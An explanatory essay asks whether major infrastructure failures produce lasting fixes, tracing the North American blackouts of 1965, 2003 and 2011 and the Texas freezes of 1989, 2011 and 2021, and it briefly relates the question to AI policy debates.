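# Do major infrastructure incidents reliably lead to lasting hardening?

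## The claim that disasters lead to lasting fixes, and how to test it

Infrastructure means the systems that most other activity depends on, such as power grids, railways, bridges, air traffic control and, more recently, the software and cloud services that run in data centres. When one of these systems fails on a large scale, engineers and officials usually look for the cause and propose changes. Hardening is a change to equipment, rules or operation that makes a system less likely to fail, or makes its failures smaller. Insulating a power plant's pipes counts as hardening if it keeps the plant running in a frost, and so does requiring grid operators to rehearse emergencies. Many people believe that each disaster prompts the fixes that prevent the next.

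The strong form of the claim is that every major incident produces lasting hardening, while the weak form is that an incident only makes lasting hardening more likely. One disaster that led to no lasting fix is enough to refute the strong form. The weak form could still be true despite many such cases, because it claims only that owners and governments harden systems more often after an incident than they would have in quiet years.

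### Who relies on it

Aviation is the favourite example. In *Learning to Love Volatility*, a *Wall Street Journal* essay about institutions that gain from shocks, Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2012) wrote that air travel becomes safer after every crash because investigators find the cause and the industry removes it (the blog Farnam Street reproduces the passage). His book *Antifragile*, quoted in FutureBlind's *Mistakes = information*, makes the same point: "Every plane crash brings us closer to safety." The book also borrows an argument from Henry Petroski, a historian of engineering, that if the *Titanic* had not sunk, shipbuilders would have kept building larger liners and the eventual disaster would have been worse.

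Taleb did not extend this to every industry. Plane crashes are small relative to the whole system and independent of one another, but "every bank crash makes the next one more likely," as he put it in a line quoted by Taylor Pearson. Power grids fit the plane-crash pattern poorly because trouble in one part spreads to neighbouring parts.

Political scientists mostly defend the weak form of the claim. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events", sudden calamities that draw citizens' and policymakers' attention to a problem, and tried to explain why some of them change policy. Deverell lists several other schools of research that expect crises to make reform possible, but concludes that organizations often learn little from them, correcting the immediate error by routine without changing the principles and procedures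 behind it.

The claim also matters in AI policy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that governments can regulate new uses of AI as they arise, and point to the 2010 stock market "flash crash", which led to new curbs on automated trading. Their later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), is more guarded, crediting resilience with reducing the harm from earlier technologies but finding governments reluctant to invest in it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) rests on a related expectation, that the company can make each system safe by learning from the one before. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected that the post tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible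 evidence of immediate danger, Fortune (2025) reported. The Oman Observer's commentary *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* criticises the habit of waiting for serious harm before holding hearings and writing rules. That habit would mean going through one disaster of each kind if the strong claim were true, but could mean several if only the weak one is.

### How grids and software fail

What counts as a fix depends on how the system breaks. A grid stores very little energy in its wires, so power plants must produce at every moment about as much as customers draw. Frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, shows whether the two are in balance. It is normally 60 in North America and 50 in Europe, and the large generators spin in step with it. When customers draw more than the plants supply, the generators make up the difference with energy from their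 own motion, so they slow down and frequency falls across the whole connected grid. Voltage, the electrical pressure that pushes current through a line, varies more locally and can be too high in one region and normal in the next. Low voltage can stall motors, and high voltage can damage equipment.

Protective relays measure conditions on a line or machine and trigger a circuit breaker to disconnect it when the readings leave the safe range. This protects the equipment, but when a line is disconnected, the power it carried shifts at once to other lines. If those overload, their relays disconnect them too. In a cascading failure, such as the North American blackout of 2003, each part that disconnects overloads or disturbs others until they also disconnect. Power plants can worsen a cascade if they disconnect at the first dip, so engineers ask for ride-through, the ability of equipment to stay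 connected during a brief disturbance in voltage or frequency.

The usual last defence is load shedding, cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Relays do this automatically when frequency falls below set levels, and operators do it on instruction when they expect a shortage, as they did in the Texas freezes of 2011 and 2021.

Planners try to avoid that stage with a rule known as N-1, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any single element, such as one line, transformer or generator. If two parallel lines can carry 1,000 megawatts each, the operator may send only 1,000 megawatts over the pair, because either line must be able to carry the whole flow if the other fails. After a loss, the operator must rearrange the flows so that the grid could survive the next one. The rule gives much less protection when one cause, such as a hard frost, disables dozens of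 plants in the same night.

Software operators have their own terms for two of the practices that matter most here. A postmortem is an operator's written account of an outage, its causes and the planned fixes. In a staged rollout, the operator releases a change to a small part of a system first, and more widely only if nothing breaks.

### The learning loop

The learning loop is the series of steps from an incident to a working fix and its upkeep. Different people usually handle different steps.

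| Step | Takes in | Produces | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | A failure or near miss | A report that someone can act on | Nobody reports it, or it seems too minor to pursue |
| Investigation | Logs, damaged parts, witnesses | An account of direct and underlying causes | Investigators lack data, or stop at the part that broke |
| Recommendation | The account of causes | A ranked list of specific changes | The list is too long, too vague or aimed at the wrong cause |
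| Binding duty | The recommended changes | A rule or order with a deadline and a penalty | The advice stays voluntary, or exemptions hollow it out |
| Funding | The duty and a cost estimate | Money from owners, customers or taxpayers | Nobody has to pay, so the work waits |
| Installation | Money, parts and trained staff | A changed machine, program or procedure in use | The work is late, partial or done only on paper |
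| Upkeep | The installed fix and a yearly budget | A fix that still works years later | Budgets shrink, and the people who knew its purpose leave |

Much of this sequence comes from research on workplace safety. Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013), in *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, divided the process into 11 steps in four stages: investigating, planning interventions, intervening and evaluating. Each stage depends on the result of the one before. Drupsteen-Sint (2014), in *Improving organisational safety through better learning from incidents and accidents*, revised the model to 13 steps in five phases. She made gathering reports a separate phase and had organizations rank the causes before writing recommendations. She also described a chain model by Lindberg, Hansson and Rollenhagen, in which the whole process fails if one link fails.

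These models describe learning inside one organization, whose managers can order a change and pay for it. With public infrastructure, the investigator, the regulator, the plant owner and the customer who pays are usually separate parties, so binding duty and funding need their own steps. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a guide from a European safety and reliability association, likewise treats the effect on regulations and standards as a separate level of learning. For grids, the duty is usually a reliability standard, a written rule for grid operators and plant owners. If the standard is voluntary, it does not complete the binding duty step.

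Some of the weak points are predictable. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine have reason not to volunteer a report. When organizations turn to fixes, they sometimes choose poor ones because they have little time to weigh alternatives just after an incident, according to OSHwiki, the encyclopedia of the EU's workplace safety agency.

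To estimate how much learning is lost between an incident and a lasting fix, Drupsteen and her colleagues analysed answers from 303 Dutch safety professionals in seven sectors, including chemicals, transport, and energy and waste. Of these, 65% thought their organization investigated incidents well, 60% thought it planned the response well, 51% thought it carried out the plan well, and 38% thought it evaluated the result well. They multiplied the four figures, which gives about 7.6%, and concluded that organizations use less than 10% of what they could learn. In slides from the same year, Drupsteen added a first phase, rated at 75%, which lowered the figure to 6%.

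The multiplication is questionable because it assumes that companies that investigate well are no more likely than others to plan well. Good ratings tended to go together in the survey, where a single underlying factor explained 70% of the variation in the performance ratings. The share of organizations that do all four stages well is therefore probably higher than 7.6%, though it cannot exceed 38%, the score of the weakest stage. The ratings are also opinions, often from people who run the process themselves.

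At the three companies the researchers visited, planned actions got lost among the many others that came from audits and earlier incidents. In practice, the companies set priorities by the time and money available, so they favoured quick measures and left the more complex causes alone. The researchers found no case at any of the three where someone had checked whether a measure prevented later incidents.

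A simple calculation shows why a long loop is fragile even when every participant is competent. Suppose that each of the seven steps succeeds 90% of the time and that the steps are independent. The chance that all seven succeed is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48,

or about 48%. For the whole loop to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 98.5% of the time. These numbers are invented, and independence is an assumption. If the same neglected cases failed at every step, the overall figure would be 90%. If each step failed on a different tenth of the cases, it would be 30%. Real loops can also skip a step, as when a utility protects its plants against frost before any regulator requires it.

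### Three tests for a fix

Three questions make it possible to judge one case against another.

1. Was the fix made?
2. Did it last ten years or more?
3. Did it work when a similar stress came?

A published report is poor evidence for the first test. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that officials often produce "lessons learned" documents to prove that they have done something, and that these documents escape scrutiny because it is hard to test whether anyone learned. Better evidence is an inspection record, a changed setting or a crew that can show the new procedure in use. The ten years in the second test are a convention, long enough to outlast most managers, several budgets and the public's attention. A fix from 2021 cannot pass yet because it is too early to judge. In the third test, "similar" has to mean the same mechanism at comparable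 severity, because surviving a mild winter is little evidence that a plant can withstand a severe one. A smaller failure than last time counts as partial success.

The changes to American emergency management after the attacks of September 11, 2001 show why the first two tests are not enough. Congress moved FEMA, the federal disaster agency, into the new Department of Homeland Security and took away its preparedness functions. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, Birkland argues that the attacks had revealed no weakness in emergency management that called for this, and that the new emphasis on terrorism left the country less able to handle natural disasters. Congress returned the preparedness functions to FEMA in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed the response in 2005. Birkland concedes that Katrina might have overwhelmed the older FEMA too.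 The attacks produced a large change, and the main part of it, the new department with FEMA inside, has lasted for more than twenty years, but if Birkland is right, it was a change for the worse. A 2007 review of his book *Lessons of Disaster* notes that he separates policy change from policy learning for similar reasons.

Even if a fix passes all three tests, the incident may not have caused it, because the owner may have planned it beforehand. This matters a good deal for the weak claim, which depends on what would have happened without the disaster.

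The choice of cases can also distort the answer, because prevented disasters leave no record and repeated ones become famous. Suppose twenty regions suffer blackouts in a cold winter, and fifteen of them then protect their plants properly. Years later an equally cold winter reaches all twenty, and only the other five lose power again. A study of blackouts would find five failures to learn and no successes, whereas a study of cold winters would also find the fifteen successes. *Lessons We Don't Learn*, Donahue and Tuohy's study of emergency responders, reports that mistakes recur in incident after incident, but it calls the evidence anecdotal, and anecdotes are the most prone to this distortion. Researchers can also overcount successes if they credit a fix for years of good luck in which no serious stress tested it.

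The remedy is to study all the stresses on infrastructure, including the storms, frosts and faulty software updates that did little harm, rather than only the disasters. Near misses are the most useful of these. Drupsteen and her colleagues treat them as incidents because their causes resemble those of accidents and the outcome depends only on the defences. Researchers can identify some of the prevented disasters where operators record near misses, as American aviation does through a confidential reporting system that NASA runs.

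## From advice to enforceable rules: the blackouts of 1965 and 2003

Blackouts in 1965 and 2003 shaped how North America regulates its grid. After the first, power companies agreed on reliability standards that nobody could enforce. Congress gave such standards the force of law after the second. The investigators of the 2003 blackout also compared their findings with the advice from earlier investigations, which shows how much of that advice the companies had followed.

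### A relay setting at Niagara

At 5:16 p.m. on November 9, 1965, a backup relay disconnected one of five 230-kilovolt (kV) lines carrying power towards Toronto from the Sir Adam Beck No. 2 hydroelectric plant, on the Ontario side of the Niagara River. Its power shifted to the other four lines, and their relays disconnected them one after another, all within about two and a half seconds. The Federal Power Commission (1965), which investigated for President Lyndon Johnson, found nothing wrong with the first line. Its relay was set to trip at about 375 megawatts, well below what the line could carry. The average flow had risen to 356 megawatts, and an ordinary fluctuation pushed it past the threshold.

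The threshold was a response to an earlier failure. In 1956 a circuit breaker at Beck failed to open during a fault, and the whole plant lost its output. In January 1963 Ontario Hydro, the utility, adjusted its backup relays to detect faults farther down the lines, which required a low threshold. Loads at the time were far below it. By late 1965 breakdowns at a new steam plant had forced Ontario to import more American power, and the flow through Beck's lines had grown. The setting had been reasonable in 1963 but became dangerous because nobody revisited it as the load grew. Ontario Hydro's officials told the Commission that the people operating the system did not know about the threshold.

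With the Toronto lines gone, about 1,500 megawatts reversed direction and surged into New York State. Within four seconds the region had split into four isolated parts. New York City's utility, Consolidated Edison, held out for twelve minutes, until about 5:28 p.m. It relied on roughly 1,100 megawatts of spinning reserve, the spare capacity in plants already running, but steam plants could not raise their output fast enough. The Commission thought that cutting off parts of the city in time might have saved the rest, but industry guidelines made it "a prime consideration" to keep neighbouring systems connected. The blackout reached about 30 million people and lasted up to 13 hours.

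### Thirty-five years of voluntary rules

The Federal Power Commission concluded that such a cascade should not recur if the industry followed its advice, and that companies were already carrying out most of it. Johnson wanted the work to continue until widespread failures were "not only improbable but impossible" (American Presidency Project). But the Commission pointed out that it had no specific responsibility for the reliability of the companies it was advising. On June 5, 1967, another blackout hit the mid-Atlantic states, and the Commission's chairman had to interrupt his testimony on a pending bill to report the outage (U.S. Senate, 1967).

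The historian Julie Cohn writes that Congress considered regulating reliability but did not pass a law. Companies instead created the National Electric Reliability Council (NERC), now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, in 1968. NERC was a federation of regional councils, ten of them by 2003. It wrote standards for planning and operating the grid, and its operating policies eventually required every system to have a programme of manual and automatic load shedding, which New York City had lacked the time to improvise. NERC relied for compliance on reciprocity, peer pressure and mutual self-interest, in the words of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the main source for what happened over the next three decades.

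On July 13, 1977, lightning struck two power lines north of New York City that shared a tower, and 18 minutes later it struck two more. A relay with a bent contact disconnected another line by mistake, and another line sagged into a tree. Consolidated Edison's dispatchers had about an hour to respond this time but still lost the whole system, leaving 9 million people without power for up to 26 hours.

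The western grid failed twice in the summer of 1996. On July 2 a line in Idaho sagged into a tree, and a relay wrongly disconnected the line beside it. The resulting cascade cut power to 2 million people. Similar conditions returned the next day, but as voltage around Boise began to collapse, the operator shed load by hand and contained the trouble. These two days are the closest this history comes to a controlled experiment, and they suggest that load shedding works. On August 10, in very hot weather, two lightly loaded lines in the Northwest sagged into untrimmed trees. For about an hour the operators did not know that the grid could no longer withstand another loss, because nobody had done the studies that would have shown this. Then a third line touched a tree, and 7.5 million people lost power. A protective scheme that was out of service would have limited the lost load to less than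 7,200 megawatts, instead of 28,000.

Voluntary coordination sometimes worked. In July 1999, demand in the mid-Atlantic grid ran about 5,000 megawatts above forecast, and operators narrowly averted a voltage collapse by using every emergency measure short of manually disconnecting customers. But by the late 1990s, the conditions that had supported peer pressure were weakening. Many more companies, some with little experience of joint operation, were trading power over the same lines, and competition made utilities less willing to spend on reliability that earned no revenue.

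### The afternoon of August 14, 2003

The 2003 blackout began on a warm but not extreme day in the territory of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. Shortly after 2:14 p.m., the control room's alarm software stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it. The system had no alarm to report this failure.

At 2:41 the server running the software crashed. A backup took over, but it inherited the stalled program and crashed 13 minutes later. Computer staff received automatic pages, restarted the main server and believed at 3:08 that they had fixed the problem. The alarms were still not working, but the staff did not check with the control room. The operators saw no warnings and assumed that all was well. When a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, called about a line that had briefly disconnected, the operator disregarded the information because it did not match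 his screens.

Three 345-kV lines then failed within 36 minutes.

| Time | Line | Load when it failed, as a share of its emergency rating |
|---|---|---|
| 3:05 p.m. | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% |
| 3:32 p.m. | Hanna–Juniper | 88% |
| 3:41 p.m. | Star–South Canton | 93% |

All three lines had touched trees, and a tree-trimming crew working nearby saw the second make contact. The Task Force found that the trees had grown into space the company was supposed to keep clear. *The 2003 Northeast Blackout* (Minkel, 2008) gives a common account in which heavy current softened the first line until it drooped. The Task Force rejected that explanation because the line was at 44% of its rating and not hot enough to sag excessively. The distinction affects the remedy, since sagging calls for lower limits on current, while overgrowth calls for cutting the trees.

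FirstEnergy's operators did not understand what was happening until about 3:42. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw reliability across the region, could not warn them because its analysis tool lacked current data on a line in a neighbouring system. Meanwhile, power shifted onto the lower-voltage 138-kV lines, which began to overload, sag and disconnect one after another. At 4:05 the last important 345-kV path, the Sammis–Star line, disconnected because its relay responded to a heavy overload at low voltage as if it were a short circuit.

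After that nobody could have stopped the cascade. By 4:12 the northeastern grid had broken into separate islands, and about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario were without power. The investigators calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed could have prevented the cascade. That is about a fortieth of the 61,800 megawatts that the blackout disconnected. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme to cut demand, and its operators did not try to do it by hand.

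### Advice that companies had not taken

The Task Force published its final report in April 2004. NERC identified seven violations of its policies, four by FirstEnergy and three by the regional coordinators, but had no power to penalize any of them. Some rules were vague enough for FirstEnergy to interpret its inadequate practices as compliant. NERC had no rules on other points, including keeping trees away from lines, although lines had hit trees in 1977 and in both 1996 blackouts.

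Comparing 2003 with earlier blackouts, the report listed six causes that had appeared before:

- poor control of vegetation
- operation outside secure limits
- failure to recognize an emergency and tell neighbouring systems
- inadequate operator training
- too narrow a view of the regional grid
- poor coordination of relays and other protective devices

Three causes were new, and two of those concerned the breakdown of FirstEnergy's control computers and the lack of an adequate backup for them.

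Several earlier recommendations were specific enough to check against what FirstEnergy had in place. Investigators had advised control centres to install a display board showing which lines were loaded and which were out, but FirstEnergy's operators had none. They had also recommended that operators practise emergencies on a full-scale simulator, but FirstEnergy trained its staff on the job and had never been through a major disturbance. Investigators had urged areas without automatic load shedding to adopt it. After 1996 they had also asked utilities to watch their rights-of-way closely following wet, warm springs and to think carefully before cutting maintenance budgets.

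This is strong evidence that advice can go unheeded for years at a company where it matters, but weaker evidence about the whole industry, because the comparison covers mainly blackouts. Still, a consultant for the investigation found that FirstEnergy's practice of clearing trees from its lines every five years and flying over them twice a year was normal for the industry. The consultant concluded that normal practice was not good enough. NERC's members drafted and voted on its standards, so these could hardly be much stricter than what most members already did. NERC also had no effective way to track whether anyone carried out the recommendations from past blackouts.

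The report made 46 recommendations covering institutions, grid operation, physical and computer security, and Canadian nuclear plants. Most were technical, but the report's most important recommendation was that Congress make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties. Another would protect operators from lawsuits and retaliation if they shed load under approved guidelines. Operators had been especially reluctant to shed load in earlier emergencies.

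### The standards become law

In the summer of 2004, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004) announced a follow-up report that covered what had changed in the year since the blackout and named major remaining challenges. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) the job of approving and enforcing standards written by NERC. The first 83 standards took effect in June 2007, nearly four years after the blackout. Minkel reported that FERC could now impose fines of up to $1 million a day, depending on how flagrant the violation was and how much risk it created.

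Support for binding rules had been building before the 2003 blackout. Federal reports in 1998, 2001 and 2002 had discussed the weakness of voluntary compliance, and by 2003 NERC itself and many companies wanted a binding system. It is therefore hard to say how much of the change to credit to the blackout. But a proposal that had circulated for at least five years became law within two years of the blackout, which suggests that the blackout at least hastened it. The 1965 blackout drew comparable attention but produced no such law. One difference is that by 2003 a detailed proposal with industry support already existed.

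Companies have operated under enforceable standards for more than nineteen years, so the change passes the ten-year test. In its latest annual assessment, as summarized by the American Public Power Association (2026), NERC found that the grid performed reliably in 2025 and improved in some measurable ways, while new demand and a changing mix of power plants left less room for error. However, NERC was assessing a system it helps to regulate, and researchers disagree about whether large blackouts have become rarer over the long run.

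### Keeping trees away from lines

The fix for trees is the easiest to trace. NERC's vegetation standard, FAC-003, came into force on June 18, 2007, with the first group of mandatory rules. It required companies to prevent the kind of tree contact that could set off a cascade of outages, which had previously been left to each company's own practice.

Early results looked good. Since 2004, NERC has counted the outages caused by trees growing inside a line's right-of-way. Most occurred from July to September, when trees are tallest and lines hottest, but NERC's *Third Quarter 2009 Vegetation-Related Transmission Outages* (2009) recorded none.

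One summer without tree-caused outages proves little. FirstEnergy had no record of a sustained tree-caused outage on three of its Ohio lines from 2001 until August 14, 2003, when all three failed in one afternoon. The outage counts also start after the blackout, so they give no baseline from earlier years, when utilities may already have been paying less attention to their trees. An inspector's measurement of the gap between a branch and a wire is better evidence than a year without outages.

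ReliabilityFirst monitors compliance in a region that includes Ohio. Its *Enforcement Explained* reports that, since 2020, violations of FAC-003 have drawn the highest average penalty of any NERC standard outside the security rules, and that regulators have judged them a serious risk to the grid more often than violations of any of those other standards. Regulators are evidently still enforcing the rule, but some owners are still letting their tree-cutting programmes slip, and ReliabilityFirst reminds companies to give theirs enough staff and tools. Owners have to cut trees again every few years for as long as the line stands, so this fix depends on upkeep far more than a new relay does.

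The standard's current version, NERC's *FAC-003-5*, is also limited to overhead lines operated at 200 kV or more and lower-voltage lines that planners have specifically designated. Most vegetation outages in ReliabilityFirst's region occur on lines of 100 to 199 kV, according to ReliabilityFirst's *Vegetation Management*. There is a case for this limit, because the largest lines do the most damage when they fail and inspecting every small one would be expensive. But in 2003 an overloaded 138-kV line between Dale and West Canton sagged into a tree, and its loss helped cause the Sammis–Star line to fail two seconds later.

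### The Southwest blackout of 2011

The standards had been enforceable for four years when a blackout seriously tested them. On the afternoon of September 8, 2011, a single 500-kV line in the Southwest disconnected during maintenance work. Its power shifted to lower-voltage lines, where voltage dropped and equipment overloaded. Mirheydar (2012), in *September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout*, describes how lines and generators then disconnected in a cascade, while automatic systems shed load and separated parts of the grid. The disturbance lasted 11 minutes. About 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and Baja California lost power, according to FERC and NERC's *FERC/NERC Staff Report on the September 8, 2011 Blackout* (2012). All of San Diego lost power, and NERC's *September 2011 Southwest Blackout Event* reports that sewage spills closed beaches.

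Under the N-1 rule, which was mandatory by 2011, the loss of that line should not have caused a blackout. But the Southwest grid did not meet the rule on September 8, and its operators did not know that it didn't.

Troutman Energy Report's *FERC and NERC Release Report on the September 2011 Blackout* (2012) lists five main findings. Comparing them with those of the earlier investigations shows which weaknesses had returned.

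| Weakness | Before 2003 | August 14, 2003 | September 8, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees near lines | Contacts in 1977 and in July and August 1996 | Three 345-kV lines hit overgrown trees | Not among the five findings |
| View of neighbouring systems | Investigators called for better displays and data | MISO lacked live data on a key line | Operators lacked a real-time view of outside systems |
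| Knowledge of safe limits | Operators unaware of the danger for an hour in August 1996 | FirstEnergy did not routinely check what the next loss would do | Operators did not recognize some limits or set valid ones |
| Accurate models | Wrong estimates of generators' ability to support voltage | Investigators called for better data and exchange | Next-day studies used outdated models of outside networks |
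| Coordinated protection | The Beck relay in 1965, slow separation schemes in 1982 | A relay treated an overload as a short circuit | Nobody had properly studied and coordinated special protection schemes |
| Operator training | Investigators called for simulators | No simulator training at FirstEnergy | Not among the five findings |

Four of the five findings thus repeat weaknesses that investigators had identified in 2004. The fifth was that western operators and their regional body had not consistently recognized how lines below 100 kV affect the main grid. Lower-voltage lines had also spread the failure in Ohio, although those ran at 138 kV.

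The absence of trees from the list is only limited support for FAC-003, since a line can fail during maintenance without touching a tree. Penalties work best where someone can detect a violation beforehand, as with tree clearance, which a utility can do itself and an inspector can measure. The weaknesses that came back were in seeing a neighbour's grid, modelling it correctly and agreeing on how protective schemes will interact. These all require separate companies to share data and revise it constantly, and failures show only when the grid is under strain.

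The Southwest blackout was much smaller than the one in 2003, but that is not evidence that the new rules limited it. It happened on a different grid with different utilities, and the 2.7 million customers affected were accounts, many of them serving several people. Four years may also have been too short for the companies to absorb the first 83 standards. The joint investigation made 27 recommendations for preventing similar events in the West. WECC's *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response* records that NERC's president wrote to the regional body there in July 2012 about eight broader, systemic concerns.

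## Why Texas froze in 2011 and again in 2021

Texas had rolling blackouts during freezes in December 1989, February 2011 and February 2021, each time because cold had disabled power plants. After the first two, investigators recommended winterizing power plants and gas equipment so that they would run in freezing weather. Most of their advice was voluntary, and the third freeze caused by far the worst blackout.

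The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs a grid that serves about 90% of the state's demand. The grid can import only about 1,220 megawatts from neighbouring grids, so it depends almost entirely on its own plants.

### How cold stops a power system

In the northern United States, builders usually put boilers and turbines indoors, where the plant's heat keeps pipes from freezing. In the South, they often leave the equipment outdoors so it does not overheat in summer. A hard freeze threatens any part that holds still water. Sensing lines, the thin pipes that carry pressure or level signals to instruments, are among the weakest points because little or nothing flows through them, according to Power Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri*. If one freezes, the control system gets a false reading and may shut down a healthy unit. Valves and water lines freeze too, and ice on the blades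 stops wind turbines. Insulation, wind breaks and heat tracing (electric cable that warms a pipe) can prevent most of this, but a heating circuit can fail without anyone noticing, so staff have to test it.

Gas supply is also vulnerable. Wells bring up a little water with the gas, and this water blocks the flow when it freezes. Icy roads keep trucks from collecting the water, and once the tanks are full the well shuts down automatically. Many gas companies also run their pumps and compressors on electricity, so a blackout can cut off fuel to the plants needed to end it. FERC and NERC's *Report on Outages and Curtailments During the Southwest Cold Weather Event* (2011) found that power cuts caused or contributed to 29% of the production outages in the Permian Basin, one of the main gas fields serving the region, and 27% of those in the Fort Worth Basin.

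### The freezes of 1989 and 2011

In the first week of February 2011, many cities in the Southwest stayed below freezing for four days. ERCOT had 3,100 megawatts of reserves, more than the 2,300 its rules required. But 193 of its generating units failed or lost output within two days, and at the worst point about a third of the fleet was unavailable. ERCOT shed 4,000 megawatts of load through rotating outages that affected 3.2 million customers, which very likely prevented an uncontrolled blackout of its whole grid. Across the Southwest, frozen equipment and other direct effects of the weather accounted for 67% of the energy lost to generator failures.

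Severe cold had already hit the region in 1983, 1989, 2003, 2006, 2008 and 2010. After the 1989 blackouts, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state's electricity regulator, recommended better winterization but did not require it, and over the years plants stopped following the advice. Many of the generators that failed in 1989 failed again in 2011. The investigators wrote that many generators had "failed to adequately apply and institutionalize knowledge" from earlier freezes (quoted in BNN Bloomberg, 2021).

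When cold returned on February 10, 2011, ERCOT met record winter demand without shedding load. The weather was somewhat milder than the week before, but many of that week's repairs and protective measures were also still in place. Owners could evidently protect their plants within days, but keeping up the protection for years, through mild winters, was harder.

### What became of the 2011 advice

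The 2011 investigators made 26 recommendations about electricity. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) lists those that could have helped prevent the second disaster. The first five rows of the table come from that list.

| Recommendation in 2011 | Addressed to | What followed before February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain heat tracing and insulation, put up wind breaks, train staff every year | Plant owners and operators | A voluntary NERC guideline in 2013 |
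| Find out what temperatures existing plants can withstand | Plant owners | Some owners still did not know in 2018 |
| Consider designing new plants for the nearest city's record low | Plant owners | No binding standard |
| Get realistic estimates of plants' output before severe weather | Grid operators | Investigators had to repeat similar advice in 2019 |
| Identify gas facilities that need power during load shedding | Transmission and distribution companies | Some companies did so |
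| Make winterization plans compulsory, with penalties | States | Texas reviewed emergency plans and asked companies to declare themselves ready |

The last recommendation would have had the most force. According to The Flaw's *The Blind Eye Blizzard*, Texas instead passed Senate Bill 1133, which required the Public Utility Commission to analyse utilities' emergency plans and report on weather preparedness. *Reliability Success Story*, by Texas RE, which monitors compliance with NERC standards in the state, adds that companies had to file statements of winter readiness, and that plants could volunteer for inspection visits.

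NERC came close to proposing a national standard. In September 2012 one of its committees accepted a request for one and authorized a drafting team, whose five members all worked for power companies, including Salt River Project, an Arizona utility that had shed load in the 2011 freeze. By late March 2013 the team had held a webinar for more than 200 people and prepared a revised proposal for comment. On April 2, NERC staff told the team that two other committees wanted to stop its work.

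According to NERC's *Project 2013-01 Cold Weather Preparedness SAR Recommendation and Lessons Learned* (2013), the committees believed that the root cause of the 2011 failures was "not sharing institutional knowledge and business practices", which a voluntary guideline could address. One of the committees had approved such a guideline on March 5. The drafting team acknowledged that most of the industry opposed a standard, and recommended that NERC reject the request for one.

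Whieldon (2019) reported in *FERC/NERC report on 2018 cold snap finds mandatory generator standard needed* that some companies had raised other objections. They pointed out that NERC's standards did not require a generator to be available all the time, and they argued that winterization was not worth its cost if it would rarely pay off.

Two more freezes followed. In January 2014 cold disabled 9,800 megawatts of generation in the Southeast, and operators shed up to 300 megawatts of load. In January 2018, 183 generating units in the south-central states failed, lost output or could not start. FERC and NERC's *The South Central United States Cold Weather Bulk Electric System Event* (2019) concluded that MISO, the Midwestern grid operator, would have had to shed load promptly if it had lost one more large unit in its southern region. Whieldon noted that eight of the 21 owners and operators that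 lost generation had no winterization plan. The 2019 report called for a mandatory standard, but FERC did not approve one until August 2021, six months after the 2021 freeze.

### February 2021

The forecasts were good. On January 28, ERCOT's meteorologist began warning staff that mid-February could be as cold as 2011. When the front arrived, temperatures fell to 6°F (−14°C) in Austin and 10°F (−12°C) in Houston. Demand reached a winter record of 69,871 megawatts on the evening of February 14.

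Plants failed one after another that night, and ERCOT began shedding load at 1:20 a.m. Frequency kept falling and stayed below a critical threshold for more than four minutes before load shedding brought it back up. After nine minutes below that threshold, protective relays would have disconnected another 17,000 megawatts of plants, which could have blacked out the entire grid.

From the morning of February 15 to the early afternoon of February 17, 2021, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable in ERCOT, including plants already out for maintenance. That was nearly half of ERCOT's record winter demand. ERCOT had to shed load for more than 70 hours, with a peak of 20,000 megawatts. Two neighbouring operators, the Southwest Power Pool and MISO, shed at most 2,718 and 700 megawatts. The three peaks total 23,418 megawatts, the largest controlled load shedding in American history,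 but they did not coincide, so the sum somewhat overstates the load that was off at any one moment. The neighbours shed less partly because they could import power from farther east, where the weather was milder.

More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for four days. FERC and NERC reported that at least 210 people died, mostly from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and medical conditions that the cold made worse. That count dates from July 2021, and the full toll is probably higher because such counts miss deaths that nobody linked to the cold or the blackout.

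Freezing caused 44.2% of the generating unit outages across the affected region, and fuel problems, mainly gas shortages, caused another 31.4%. Gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell by more than half. Some of the load shedding also cut power to gas facilities that supplied power plants, as it had in 2011.

Of the outages caused by freezing, 81% occurred at temperatures above the plant's stated design minimum, when it should have kept running. Some of these minimums may have been too optimistic, since the investigators asked owners to start accounting for wind and precipitation when reporting them. Only 26 units in ERCOT, or 7%, had no winterization plan, so most of the plants that froze had a plan, but either it was inadequate or they didn't carry it out properly.

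### Rare events and voluntary advice

Severe freezes are a rarer problem for a single plant owner than for grid operators. A plant near Houston may go ten years without a frost hard enough to stop it, so its owner could reasonably doubt that winterization would pay. But the 2021 investigators counted four freezes in ten years that had endangered American grids, and operators shed load in three of them. The region had also seen colder weather before 2021. Temperatures in Houston and Galveston fell lower in the winter of 1989, which is still the coldest on record there.

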